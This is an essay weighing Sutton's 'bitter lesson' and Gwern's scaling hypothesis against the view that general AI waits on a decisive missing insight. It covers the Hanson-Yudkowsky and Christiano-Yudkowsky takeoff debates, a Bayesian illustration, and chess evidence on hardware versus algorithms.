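# The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis as replies to the missing-insight view of general AI

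## The claim that general AI waits on a missing insight

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers have been trying to build one since the 1950s and still disagree about what is missing. Some hold the missing-insight view, that general AI requires one or a few discoveries nobody has made yet and that capability will jump when the last of them is made. Others hold the sufficiency claim, that known methods are enough for general AI given enough computing power and data. The usual reasons for doubting the missing-insight view come from two essays, Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) and Gwern Branwen's essay on the scaling hypothesis (2020). Both credit progress in AI to simple methods run with more computation. Systems built this way have improved greatly since then, and the dispute is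 now over whether their success proves that general AI needs no decisive new idea or only that nobody has found that idea yet.

### Terms

Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines it as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. The report carefully states the sufficiency claim, which is that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, if experts had two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run. Davidson calls the amount highly uncertain and very large compared with the biggest training runs of the time. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because the amount might be more than anyone could ever provide, in which case the arrival of AGI would still depend on a new idea.

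Takeoff is the period in which AI becomes dramatically more powerful and changes society on a large scale. *Takeoff*, a chapter in a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes timelines, which concern when transformative AI arrives, from takeoff speed, which concerns how abruptly capability and impact then grow. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, growth goes from 3% a year to something like 3,000% without stopping at 30%. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be very quick by ordinary standards. The two differ in whether weaker AI systems have already changed the world by the time the strongest ones appear.

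Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly makes small changes to these numbers to bring the program's output closer to the training examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data.

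For a language model the first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over all tokens, of ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

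A model that gave the right token a probability of 1/8 every time would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. At 1/4, the loss would be ln 4, about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it would be 8 and 4 in these cases. A lower loss or perplexity shows that a model predicts text better, but not which abilities will come with the improvement. Much of the dispute about scaling is about how better prediction relates to those abilities.

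New ideas can contribute to general AI as gradual or decisive insights. A gradual insight is necessary for general AI, but its benefits arrive in steps, through weak early versions. A decisive insight takes AI from clearly below human generality to beyond it in a short time. Showing that AI still needs new ideas is therefore not enough to show that it needs a decisive insight.

### The argument in steps

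The argument starts from the claim that intelligence has a compact core. People do well in a huge variety of fields for which evolution gave them no special instincts, so these fields must share deep subproblems that a limited set of mental algorithms handles. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a page on a wiki about AI safety disputes, collects the evidence people offer for this claim. One item is the size of the human genome, about 750 megabytes. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, so whatever evolution built into the brain has to fit into less than that. Another item is a list of past conceptual advances, such as Bayesian networks and Judea Pearl's work on causality, with the suggestion that AGI needs a few more of the same sort.

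The genome figure sets only a loose upper limit, since a few hundred megabytes can hold a great deal of messy detail. The code that trains a language model is far smaller still, so even if general intelligence has a compact core, researchers may already have it.

The missing-insight view also holds that AI systems are not much use until the last piece is in place. Thane Ruthenis stated this in its purest form in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), which treats general intelligence as a binary property and argues that a system without it cannot do anything truly transformative. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described the period before the breakthrough as some decades of "useful toys and interesting specialists", until suddenly someone gets it right.

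In *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), Alexander pictured a single key insight that turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence", so that AI jumps from far below the human level to that level or past it. The size of the jump would depend on the overhang, meaning the existing resources or abilities that developers could immediately combine with the insight. If fast chips are already plentiful when somebody finds the missing algorithm, the first general AI can be large and fast from the start.

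A compact core does not by itself imply a jump in capability. If researchers find the core early, when nobody can afford to run it at scale, capability rises only as fast as the hardware improves, and the takeoff is gradual even though there was a secret sauce. The last piece might also be a minor adjustment rather than a breakthrough, a case the wiki page calls a "missing gear".

A jump could also happen without any missing idea. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes, though the rate of progress is the same.

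### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.) Much of the debate was about self-improvement, but it rested on a disagreement about what AI consists of. Yudkowsky asked how much of the problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty", and bet on the insights. He came close to stating the whole missing-insight argument in a comment explaining why he would not cite Peter Cheeseman as a neutral witness. As far as he could tell, he and Cheeseman had independently reached the idea that general AI mostly doesn't work without all its parts, and that once they are all there it undergoes something like the change from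 chimpanzee to human.

Hanson thought a few deep ideas would not achieve much by themselves. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed an audience of a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had the key ideas decades early, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that the team would have done much better if it could have traveled through time to see modern software, because a useful tool also takes "thousands of small insights" that accumulate among a large community of builders and users. Hanson was also sympathetic to Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky took that as a sign that he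 and Hanson had extremely different pictures of how intelligence works.

Hanson later narrowed the dispute to "the lumpiness and number of key insights" that a capable AGI requires. He agreed that if one or two unforeseen insights were enough to produce an AI far more capable than its predecessors, a small team might build it and stay ahead long enough to matter. But he denied that so few insights would be enough, and he conceded that nobody could easily prove either side wrong.

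Yudkowsky expected general AI to come from compact ideas, while Hanson expected it to come from accumulated content and thought the first human-level machines would be uploaded human brains. Neither expected scaling to produce it. Modern language models fit neither view very well, because they combine a simple design with an enormous amount of human writing as training data. Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better* still give each man partial credit.

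### Christiano's reply

Christiano continued the gradualist argument in "Takeoff speeds", posted on 24 February 2018. The essay reviews the reasons people give for expecting a fast takeoff and discusses the missing insight under the heading "Finding the secret sauce". Christiano replied that this sort of thing "doesn't seem common historically", and he saw no reason to expect it more of AGI than of other technologies. He wrote that past applications of AI, the closest analogies he could find, had "a relatively small loading on key-insights". He asked believers in fast takeoff for their best historical examples so that the discussion could turn to specific cases.

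Christiano bases this on a more general argument. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, with economic growth and military power almost as great. None of this depends on scaling. Christiano wrote before OpenAI had released its first GPT language model, and the reasoning would apply equally to an AI made of hand-written rules.

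He disagreed with the idea that generality appears suddenly at a threshold. If generality is so helpful, he argued, designers will want it early and will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it, so it will first appear in systems that are weak in other ways. He even thought researchers could already have built an AI that would learn to arbitrarily high levels of ability given enough time, but had not bothered because it would be very slow and its generality would not improve performance. He did not spell that argument out, and said his case did not depend on it.

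An argument from how often things happen leaves room for exceptions, and Christiano himself named nuclear weapons as the biggest. By Alexander's account, he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. A reader of the essay suggested how such an exception could arise. Researchers might be solving some crucial subproblem with an algorithm whose running time grows far too steeply with the size of the problem. Finding an algorithm of a better class would then bring a sudden, very large speed-up, especially if the hardware were already available. Christiano replied that he knew of no such case with significant economic impact, and that even one would shift his view a little. In a chat with Yudkowsky in September 2021, he added that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot of work. AI was a small field in 2008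 but is now among the most heavily searched areas in technology, so an overlooked idea that brings a large gain for little work is less likely, though far from impossible.

The history of technology only partly supports Christiano. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found that famous advances tend to have lesser-known forerunners, as Christiano would expect. But Korzekwa also found that the first version of a new technology almost always has very low practical value, and that the technology then improves very quickly. Korzekwa had not checked rigorously how widely these patterns hold. If they do hold, a worse version usually comes first, but it may be too poor to change anything, and a good one may follow soon after.

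### Nineteen insights out of twenty

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in a September 2021 chat, later published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that one can look back from any invention and find earlier systems that pointed to it. But he rejected the inference that a nearly complete design has nearly the full effect. A precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights, he argued, need not have 95% of the later system's intelligence.

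His best example is AlphaGo, the Go program from the company DeepMind. Only a little of what it used was new, counting everything down to matrix multiplication, yet it broke the trend in Go-playing strength. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. He also asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that carried a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. These last two examples are weaker because customers flock to the leader in such markets, so a rival whose product works nearly as well can still end up with next to nothing. They show a jump in impact, while the missing-insight view needs a jump in ability. AlphaGo is an example of that, but only in a single game.

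Yudkowsky also sketched how the last insight might work in general AI. Suppose a system already has perception, imagination, a library of concepts, memory for events and memory for skills, all of which chimpanzees have. With some capacity for reflection added, it would think like a human, but its owners could make it a hundred times larger by adding chips, and it could run some of its thoughts ten thousand times faster. In this example the last insight is small, and most of the gain in ability comes from the overhang of available computing power.

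He offered such scenarios as counterexamples to an inference and warned readers not to treat any one of them as the basis of his whole view. They succeed as counterexamples because they show that a jump is possible even when nearly all the parts exist beforehand. They don't show how probable a jump is, so Christiano's question about how often such jumps occur still needs an answer. Yudkowsky's answer was mainly the gap between chimpanzees and humans, a case that depends on what evolution was selecting for.

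The two men also talked past each other about economic output. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend up to the end, because regulation keeps new technology out of use. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval causes the delay. Very capable systems could therefore exist for years without changing output much, which makes output a poor gauge of whether AI lacks an insight.

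### Three versions and what they predicted

Believers in a missing insight hold at least three positions on what scaling can do in the meantime, and these implied quite different things for the years after 2019. They seldom wrote down dated predictions, so most of what follows is inference. Christiano complained that this left him unsure how much any given event should change his mind. He read Yudkowsky as expecting weak AI systems to have very little impact, so he thought more impact would count in favor of the gradualists' view.

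The most sweeping position is that scaling yields nothing general at all. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) listed machines that recognise speech, win chess matches, diagnose diseases and drive cars, but denied that any of them was "the slightest bit intelligent". Someone who held this position in 2019 should have expected larger systems to do better at the tasks their developers trained them for, but not to pick up a wide range of new tasks as a by-product of getting bigger. This version is the closest to the original argument, because it keeps the claim that incomplete systems are of little use. It is also the easiest to refute, since a single family of models that grew broadly useful through scale would be enough.

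The second position is that scaling achieves a lot and then stalls. Yudkowsky's remarks in 2021 lean this way. He said that training memorises shallow, overlapping patterns on a huge scale, and that these combine into "a weird pseudo-intelligence" wherever there is enough data but don't generalise much beyond it. In a 2023 TED talk, he guessed that superintelligence was zero to two breakthroughs away, each the size of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* (2025) thought language models lacked anything like the brain's subcortical areas, and expected AGI to be "extra stuff stapled to an LLM" rather than a wholly new paradigm.

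This position implied that progress after 2019 would be fast and broad, then reach a ceiling where more compute would help little and the same weaknesses would persist from one generation of models to the next. Its holders no longer claim that incomplete systems are useless, so they need another reason to expect a jump, and the overhang is that reason. If models are already superhuman in several respects when the missing piece is found, the first complete system will have all those strengths from the start. Christiano could then be right that weaker AI transforms the economy first, and there could still be a sharp jump at the end. The ceiling is the weak point of this position, because nobody has to say where it is and anyone can move it a little higher after each advance. The prediction can therefore be tested only if someone fixed the level beforehand.

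The remaining possibility is that scaling never stalls but something better overtakes it. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave an early statement of this in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018). Each AI design has its own curve of improvement, which may be perfectly smooth. Soares asked whether progress towards AGI would come mainly from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems on much steeper ones. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's later game-playing program. Its learning showed no massive jump, but DeepMind had rebuilt AlphaGo's architecture rather than just training it a little more, and the new system learned at a qualitatively faster rate. Byrnes expects something similar on a larger scale, with a new paradigm that needs very little further work to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence.

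Soares's picture allows for smooth progress from scaling after 2019, so no amount of it can count directly against him. Evidence on the overtaking version has to come mainly from how new methods have performed when they replaced old ones. Katja Grace, a researcher whose writing on takeoff Yudkowsky commented on in the same post, replied that this was what she usually meant by a discontinuity: one system doing much better than the one before it.

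## What the bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis claim

### Sutton's argument

Rich Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, wrote *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) as two pages of advice to other AI researchers. His argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case building in their own knowledge of the problem would be almost the only way to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake programs that can't.

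Sutton finds the same four steps in the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build what they know into their systems. This helps in the short term, and they enjoy it. Later the systems stop improving, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. Then a breakthrough comes from people who took the opposite approach and scaled up computation through search and learning. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the winning approach is not the one most researchers had hoped for.

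Sutton grants that a system could have both built-in knowledge and a great deal of computation, but he thinks the two compete in practice. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. Hand-built knowledge also complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

A program searches when it works through possible actions and their consequences, as a chess program does with moves. It learns when it adjusts itself to data or to the results of its own play. With more computation, it can look further ahead or train for longer without a redesign. Sutton knows of no other methods that seem to scale without limit in this way.

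Sutton's second lesson is that what people know about space, objects, symmetry or each other is endlessly complex, so designers should stop looking for simple ways to write it down. They should build in only "meta-methods", methods that can find and capture this complexity. Sutton wants AI agents that can make discoveries as people do, and he thinks that building in what people have already discovered only hides how discovery works.

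In the 2008 debate, this counts against Hanson's sympathy for the hand-written knowledge of Cyc. It counts less against Yudkowsky. If the content of a mind is too complex to build in, the designer has to contribute a fairly compact method of learning, and the essay doesn't imply that researchers already had the right one in 2019. Sutton leaves this open when he writes that, in speech recognition, massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Researchers had to find that means, which was at first the hidden Markov model, a statistical model of how sounds follow one another, and later deep learning. In Go it included learning from self-play, and in vision it was convolution, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image. Someone who believes in a missing insight can accept the whole essay and add that one more means of this kind is still to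 be found.

### Gwern's argument

The second essay, Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, was a response to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. This language model had picked up a wide range of skills just by learning to predict text. Gwern went much further than Sutton and called the benefits of scale "the secret of AGI". According to this hypothesis, simple units and simple learning algorithms produce intelligence when developers apply them to varied experience on a large enough scale, and no special module for reasoning or abstraction is needed.

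Gwern argues that a large network contains a vast number of possible smaller models of its data. Those that memorise examples or exploit superficial features are the quickest to learn, so they do well early in training. If the data are few or easy, they keep doing well and training ends there. In Gwern's example, a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up. But text from the whole internet contains far more sums than that, so beyond some point the general procedure takes less space than memorising them, and training settles on it. Gwern expects networks to learn logic, causal reasoning and the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the same way. The data have to be hard and varied for the shortcuts to fail, and the network has to be large enough to hold what replaces them.

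Gwern argues that even a task as simple as predicting text can teach all this, and gives a rough account of how the loss falls as a model learns. The loss is in bits per character, which is the same measure as before but with logarithms to base 2 and characters in place of tokens. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Knowing how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and knowing which words exist brings it down to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains look tiny. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" in a sentence about a woman saves at most one bit, which is less than 0.02 bits per character when spread over a sentence of 70 characters. People reach about 0.7 bits per character. Closing the small remaining gap between a good model and a person therefore requires nearly everything one would call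 understanding, such as knowing whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak.

Gwern had known this argument for years without believing it. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but the argument doesn't guarantee that training will ever reach that loss. Doing so might take more text than exists or an impossibly large network, and abstraction might need a different architecture altogether. Gwern changed position because GPT-3's loss kept falling as predicted. An extrapolation that Gwern called irresponsible suggests that predicting text as well as a person does would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's training compute. That may be more than anyone can pay for, as with Davidson's version of the sufficiency claim.

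The strong form of the hypothesis also has a condition: ever larger networks will show ever more sophisticated behaviour "once we find a scalable architecture". Gwern's examples of such architectures are convolution and self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the others. Gwern thought researchers had already met this condition, and doubted that the transformer had been essential, since older recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, would probably have worked too at greater expense. But Gwern also recalls that in 2004 there were no general algorithms that one could throw compute at, and attributes their later arrival to the growth in available compute.

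Gwern also describes a weak form of the scaling hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind. On this view, AGI requires researchers to reproduce the mammalian brain module by module. Each module can be scaled up, but somebody has to invent it first, and compute is useful mainly for finding the right algorithms. Gwern adds that this approach should bring few surprises "until the final assembly". This resembles Yudkowsky's idea that general AI mostly doesn't work until all its parts are there, so a person can believe both in this form of scaling and in a missing insight.

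### Three claims that people run together

People who cite these essays against the missing-insight view often combine three claims. The historical claim is that systems relying on built-in human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that use more computation. The sufficiency claim is that scale is enough, and gradualism is the expectation that capability will rise without a jump. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "soft" reading of Sutton, which is the historical claim, from a "hard" reading, on which scale is all you need. Sutton's evidence supports only the soft reading.

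The historical claim does not imply the sufficiency claim, because Sutton's cases compare existing general methods with hand-built ones, not with general methods nobody has thought of yet. A new learning algorithm that beats today's on the same compute could well improve further with more compute, and its success would be another example of the bitter lesson.

Most of Sutton's cases are also tasks with a clear score. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, points out that researchers chose chess because they assumed a machine could master it only by thinking as people do. Programs then won at chess by search, without doing anything most people would call thinking. General methods could keep succeeding at such tasks for a long time without producing general intelligence.

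The historical claim also has exceptions and gives no dates. The scientist Michael Nielsen complains that "ultimately", the crucial word in Sutton's thesis, might mean five years or a hundred, and that hybrids of expert knowledge and computation often win in the meantime. In some physics problems, learning is close to hopeless unless researchers build in the known symmetries. When Nielsen wrote, human insight into algorithms had contributed far more than Moore's law to factoring large integers. He treats the lesson as a rule of thumb. Sutton later said something similar, calling it in 2025 an observation about one period of 70 years that need not apply to the next 70.

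The sufficiency claim does not imply that progress will be gradual. In Gwern's account, a network that memorises sums may switch to real addition fairly abruptly, and a problem that is hopeless at a small scale can become easy at a large one. Spending alone could also cause a jump, releasing an overhang without any new idea. GPT-3 cost only a few million dollars to train, and Gwern thought OpenAI's rivals had the hardware and the budgets but lacked conviction. A company that acquired the conviction could have multiplied its training compute a hundredfold in one step, then run thousands of copies of the trained model on the same machines.

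Sutton does not describe gradual progress either. Progress levels off in the third step of his history, and a rival approach produces a breakthrough in the fourth. His history is therefore a reasonable place to look for precedents for a decisive insight.

Gradualism doesn't depend on the bitter lesson or the scaling hypothesis. Christiano argued for it without assuming anything about scaling. Progress would also look smooth if general AI required only insights that arrived gradually.

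Even if the sufficiency claim is true, a decisive insight could lead to general AI before scaling does. Known methods might require a computer that nobody can afford until 2050, and someone might find a far cheaper method in 2030.

### Whether language models are the general method

Most people who build language models assume they are following Sutton's advice. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) says they treat Sutton's essay almost as scripture. They ask whether each new idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it improves without further work as computation grows, and they assume scaling laws show that language models pass this test.

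Sutton is unsure whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they are a way of using massive computation. But he said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and the supply of that knowledge is limited to what is on the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

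His reason is that learning needs a goal and a way to find out whether an action was right. A model trained on text learns what a person would say in a situation but not what will happen if it acts, and once it is in use, an unexpected result doesn't change its parameters. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson and guessed that they amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

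Patel replied that imitation prepares a model to learn from experience. A program that knows nothing will almost never solve a hard mathematics problem by trial and error, so developers have almost no successes to reward. A model trained on a great deal of human text solves some problems, and developers can then train it on those successes. Patel pointed out that models trained first on text and then with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast episode, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), he accepted several of Sutton's criticisms but still held that the two kinds of learning are continuous with each other. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, found Sutton's description of language models "deeply confused", but allowed that a design that learns continually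 might be better. One of Mowshowitz's readers noted that reasoning training rewards a model for reaching the right answer, not for reproducing human reasoning.

That seems to be a goal in Sutton's own sense, at least where a computer can check the answer. Sutton responded that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning with known rules, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn what its actions lead to. He agreed that one could always start with human knowledge and add experience later, but said that in practice this had always turned out badly because people got locked into the knowledge. Here he is applying his historical claim to a case that is still undecided.

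Sutton's 2019 essay partly conflicts with his position here. In it, he praises deep learning for using huge training sets to recognise speech, and those sets were largely recordings that people had transcribed. If learning from transcripts counted as a general method, learning from web pages should too. But relying on web text does change the explanation of language models' success. Rogers suggests that they work because of the scale of human data as well as computation. If so, their record is weaker evidence that computation will be enough once the data run out. Patel (2025) adds in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a supply chain of companies now builds practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or to write financial models in Excel. This looks more like Sutton's first step than pretraining did.

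Sutton now believes that general AI needs ideas that are still missing. He told Sequoia Capital that the bitter lesson does not remove the need for "fancy algorithms", but means that they have to scale with computation. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning throughout their lives. Javed calls the lack of such learning "absolutely an algorithmic gap". If you update a large network on one new example at a time, it loses much of what it had learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes to fix this by learning a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights hardly change when a new example comes in, and by continually adding random units and testing whether they are useful.

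These would be new insights about learning, but Sutton and Javed do not describe them as one decisive discovery. Sutton's research plan has twelve steps. Javed expects their systems to do worse than existing ones before they do better, and he thinks the big laboratories won't try the approach for that reason. This view is closer to gradual insight, but it would match Soares's overtaking version if the new systems then improved much faster than the old ones.

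Doubts have also come from supporters of scaling. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that in the early days of deep learning the ideas were all there, but the field lacked data, compute and the conviction that they would work. Sutskever later called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

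### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) argued that human ingenuity had only moved to other places within AI. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard tool for labelling images. Its designers build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought that making a network learn this too would be pedantic and would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

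The systems also lacked other knowledge. One network, trained for autonomous driving, mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red. More training images might fix the problem, but people would have to collect and label them. Brooks regarded that as another way of building in the knowledge. People also choose the network, decide how to train it and design special chips to run it. He called it "sleight of hand" to leave out this human work, and wanted researchers to count all the resources a solution uses, including electricity. A self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a human brain.

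Evidence against Brooks's view of convolution came fairly soon. Nottingham's *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On* describes the Vision Transformer of 2020, which cuts an image into patches and lets every patch attend to every other. Its designers dropped the built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels matter most, and the system still reached the best results of its time after training on more than 300 million images. The network could learn what Brooks thought it pedantic to make it learn, though he would have counted the number of images it needed against it.

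A more general answer is that some products of human ingenuity apply to more problems than others. An architecture that can learn from any sequence is useful for text, images and much else, whereas a rule about where to put a rook is useful only in chess. Sutton wanted people to build the more general kind. He himself named convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" as what computer vision researchers had kept after discarding the rest. So the historical claim holds up fairly well against Brooks's objection, provided it is about knowledge of a particular subject and not human ingenuity in general.

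The sufficiency claim holds up less well, because if people have had to contribute new designs at every stage of scaling, the methods known at the start of each stage were not quite enough, or at least not at a price anyone would pay. But most of what Brooks lists is accumulated engineering in network designs, training sets and chips, which resembles Hanson's thousands of small insights much more than one big missing insight. Only one of his points suggests something bigger. A person may need only a handful of examples to learn what a network learns from millions, and Brooks concluded that "something is missing".

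### How much the success of scaling should count

Suppose, then, that scaling has worked steadily since 2019. How far this should lower anyone's confidence in a decisive insight depends on how likely it was if a decisive insight really is to come. Bayes's rule makes this exact:

probability of a view after the evidence = (its prior probability × the probability of the evidence if it is true) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the views)

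This example uses invented numbers to compare three mutually exclusive accounts of how general AI will come about: by scaling known methods, through gradual insight, or through a decisive insight. Each account has a prior probability of one third. The probability of steady success is 0.8 if known methods are enough and 0.5 if gradual insight is needed, since progress might then have slowed while the field waited for the next idea. The table shows the effect of varying the probability of steady success if a decisive insight is needed.

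| Probability of steady success if a decisive insight is to come | Known methods suffice, afterwards | Gradual insight, afterwards | Decisive insight, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 24% | 38% |

With 0.4, decisive insight falls from 33% to about 24%, which is hardly a refutation. With 0.05, it falls to about 4%. With 0.8, it rises slightly as gradual insight falls.

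Each row fits somebody's view. A person who said in 2019 that scaling would produce nothing general has to accept about 0.05. Soares, who expected existing systems to improve smoothly until a better design overtook them, can fairly claim 0.8. Those who expected scaling to achieve a lot and then stall should accept a low number if models have passed a ceiling they named beforehand. If they never named one, they can't choose 0.8 now that they know the result, and their opponents can't assign them 0.05 either. Gwern asked sceptics for such earlier predictions in 2020, writing, "Did you predict—in writing—capabilities like GPT-3?"

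Believers in scaling have to meet the same demand, and the 0.8 in the example may be too favorable to them. Gwern expected the gains to start tailing off by about 100 billion parameters and was surprised when GPT-3 passed that size with no sign of this. Gwern also knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers where GPT-3's abilities would appear.

Successive generations of models are also not independent tests of the two accounts. Someone who has watched scaling work four times will expect it to work a fifth time whichever account is true, so the fifth success is much weaker evidence than the first. If five generations each improve on the last, applying the middle row's probabilities five times would lower the probability of decisive insight to about 3%, but that would be right only if each generation were a fresh test.

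## The historical record of ideas and computing power

Sutton tells the histories of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision in a paragraph each. In all four, general methods overtook built-in knowledge, though less cleanly than he suggests. New ideas also contributed a great deal, and in chess people have measured how much.

### Chess

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second using 480 custom chips. Sutton attributes the win to massive, deep search. He recalls that it dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had relied on human understanding of the game.

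But Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Its chips scored positions on more than 8,000 features, up from about 6,400 in the version that lost to Kasparov in 1996. The designers wanted to include every scoring rule from the chess books, plus rules for the known weaknesses of computers, and they consulted the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They treated chip speed as secondary. Hand-written scoring rules survived in the strongest programs for another two decades. Stockfish, one of the best of these, did not add a trained neural network for scoring positions until 2020.

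Chess is unusually good for comparing ideas with hardware because the Elo rating gives a common scale of playing strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings and computing power of 31 programs from 1957 to 2019. Ten times as much computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength.

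Programs on faster machines were usually also later programs with better software, and under this method the gains from both are counted as gains from hardware. Thompson and colleagues describe the remaining 12% as covering algorithmic improvement that was independent of computing power, so the 88% attributed to hardware includes whatever programmers invented to exploit faster machines.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, attributed roughly half of the progress in both chess and Go to hardware. Across the tasks in the study, which also included factoring and physics simulation, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. The improvements were mostly small and accumulated fairly smoothly over the years. Grace called the chess estimates very noisy. On one rating list, nearly all the recent progress came in a single jump in 2008, when the program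 Deep Rybka 3 took the lead and the list's organisers switched to faster computers at about the same time.

A cleaner method is to run new programs on old hardware. The blogger hippke did this with Stockfish 8, released in 2016, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) and again, with better data on processor speeds, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). On a good home computer from 1997, Stockfish would have played at Kasparov's level, which the programs actually running on home computers did not reach until about 2006. It needed to examine only about 100,000 positions per move to do so.

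When Deep Blue won, ordinary computers were already fast enough to beat the champion and lacked only the software. This was an overhang of the kind the missing-insight view relies on. But the missing software came from two decades of improvements by many programmers, and no single idea would have supplied it.

The opposite test runs an old program on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke first tried a program from the 1990s, which lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern version of Stockfish. In a more informative match between the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, the older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play equally well, while affordable processors had become only about eight times faster in those years. By this measure, hardware explains 30% to 50% of the progress and software the rest, at least in the very fast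 games that hippke had time to run.

The two tests can give different answers because programmers write for the machines of their own day, as Christiano pointed out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He later examined Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. Modern software could have won that title with about a fiftieth of the computation, whereas modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. But no practical amount of hardware would bring Fritz up to the standard of recent programs, so software mattered more when the test was matching modern play.

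The value of an idea depends on how much computation people can give it. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, needs about twice as much computation as the conventional program Stockfish 8 to play equally well on a 1990s PC. If someone had invented neural-network chess programs in 1995, they would have looked like a step backwards. On modern machines, they can beat conventional programs.

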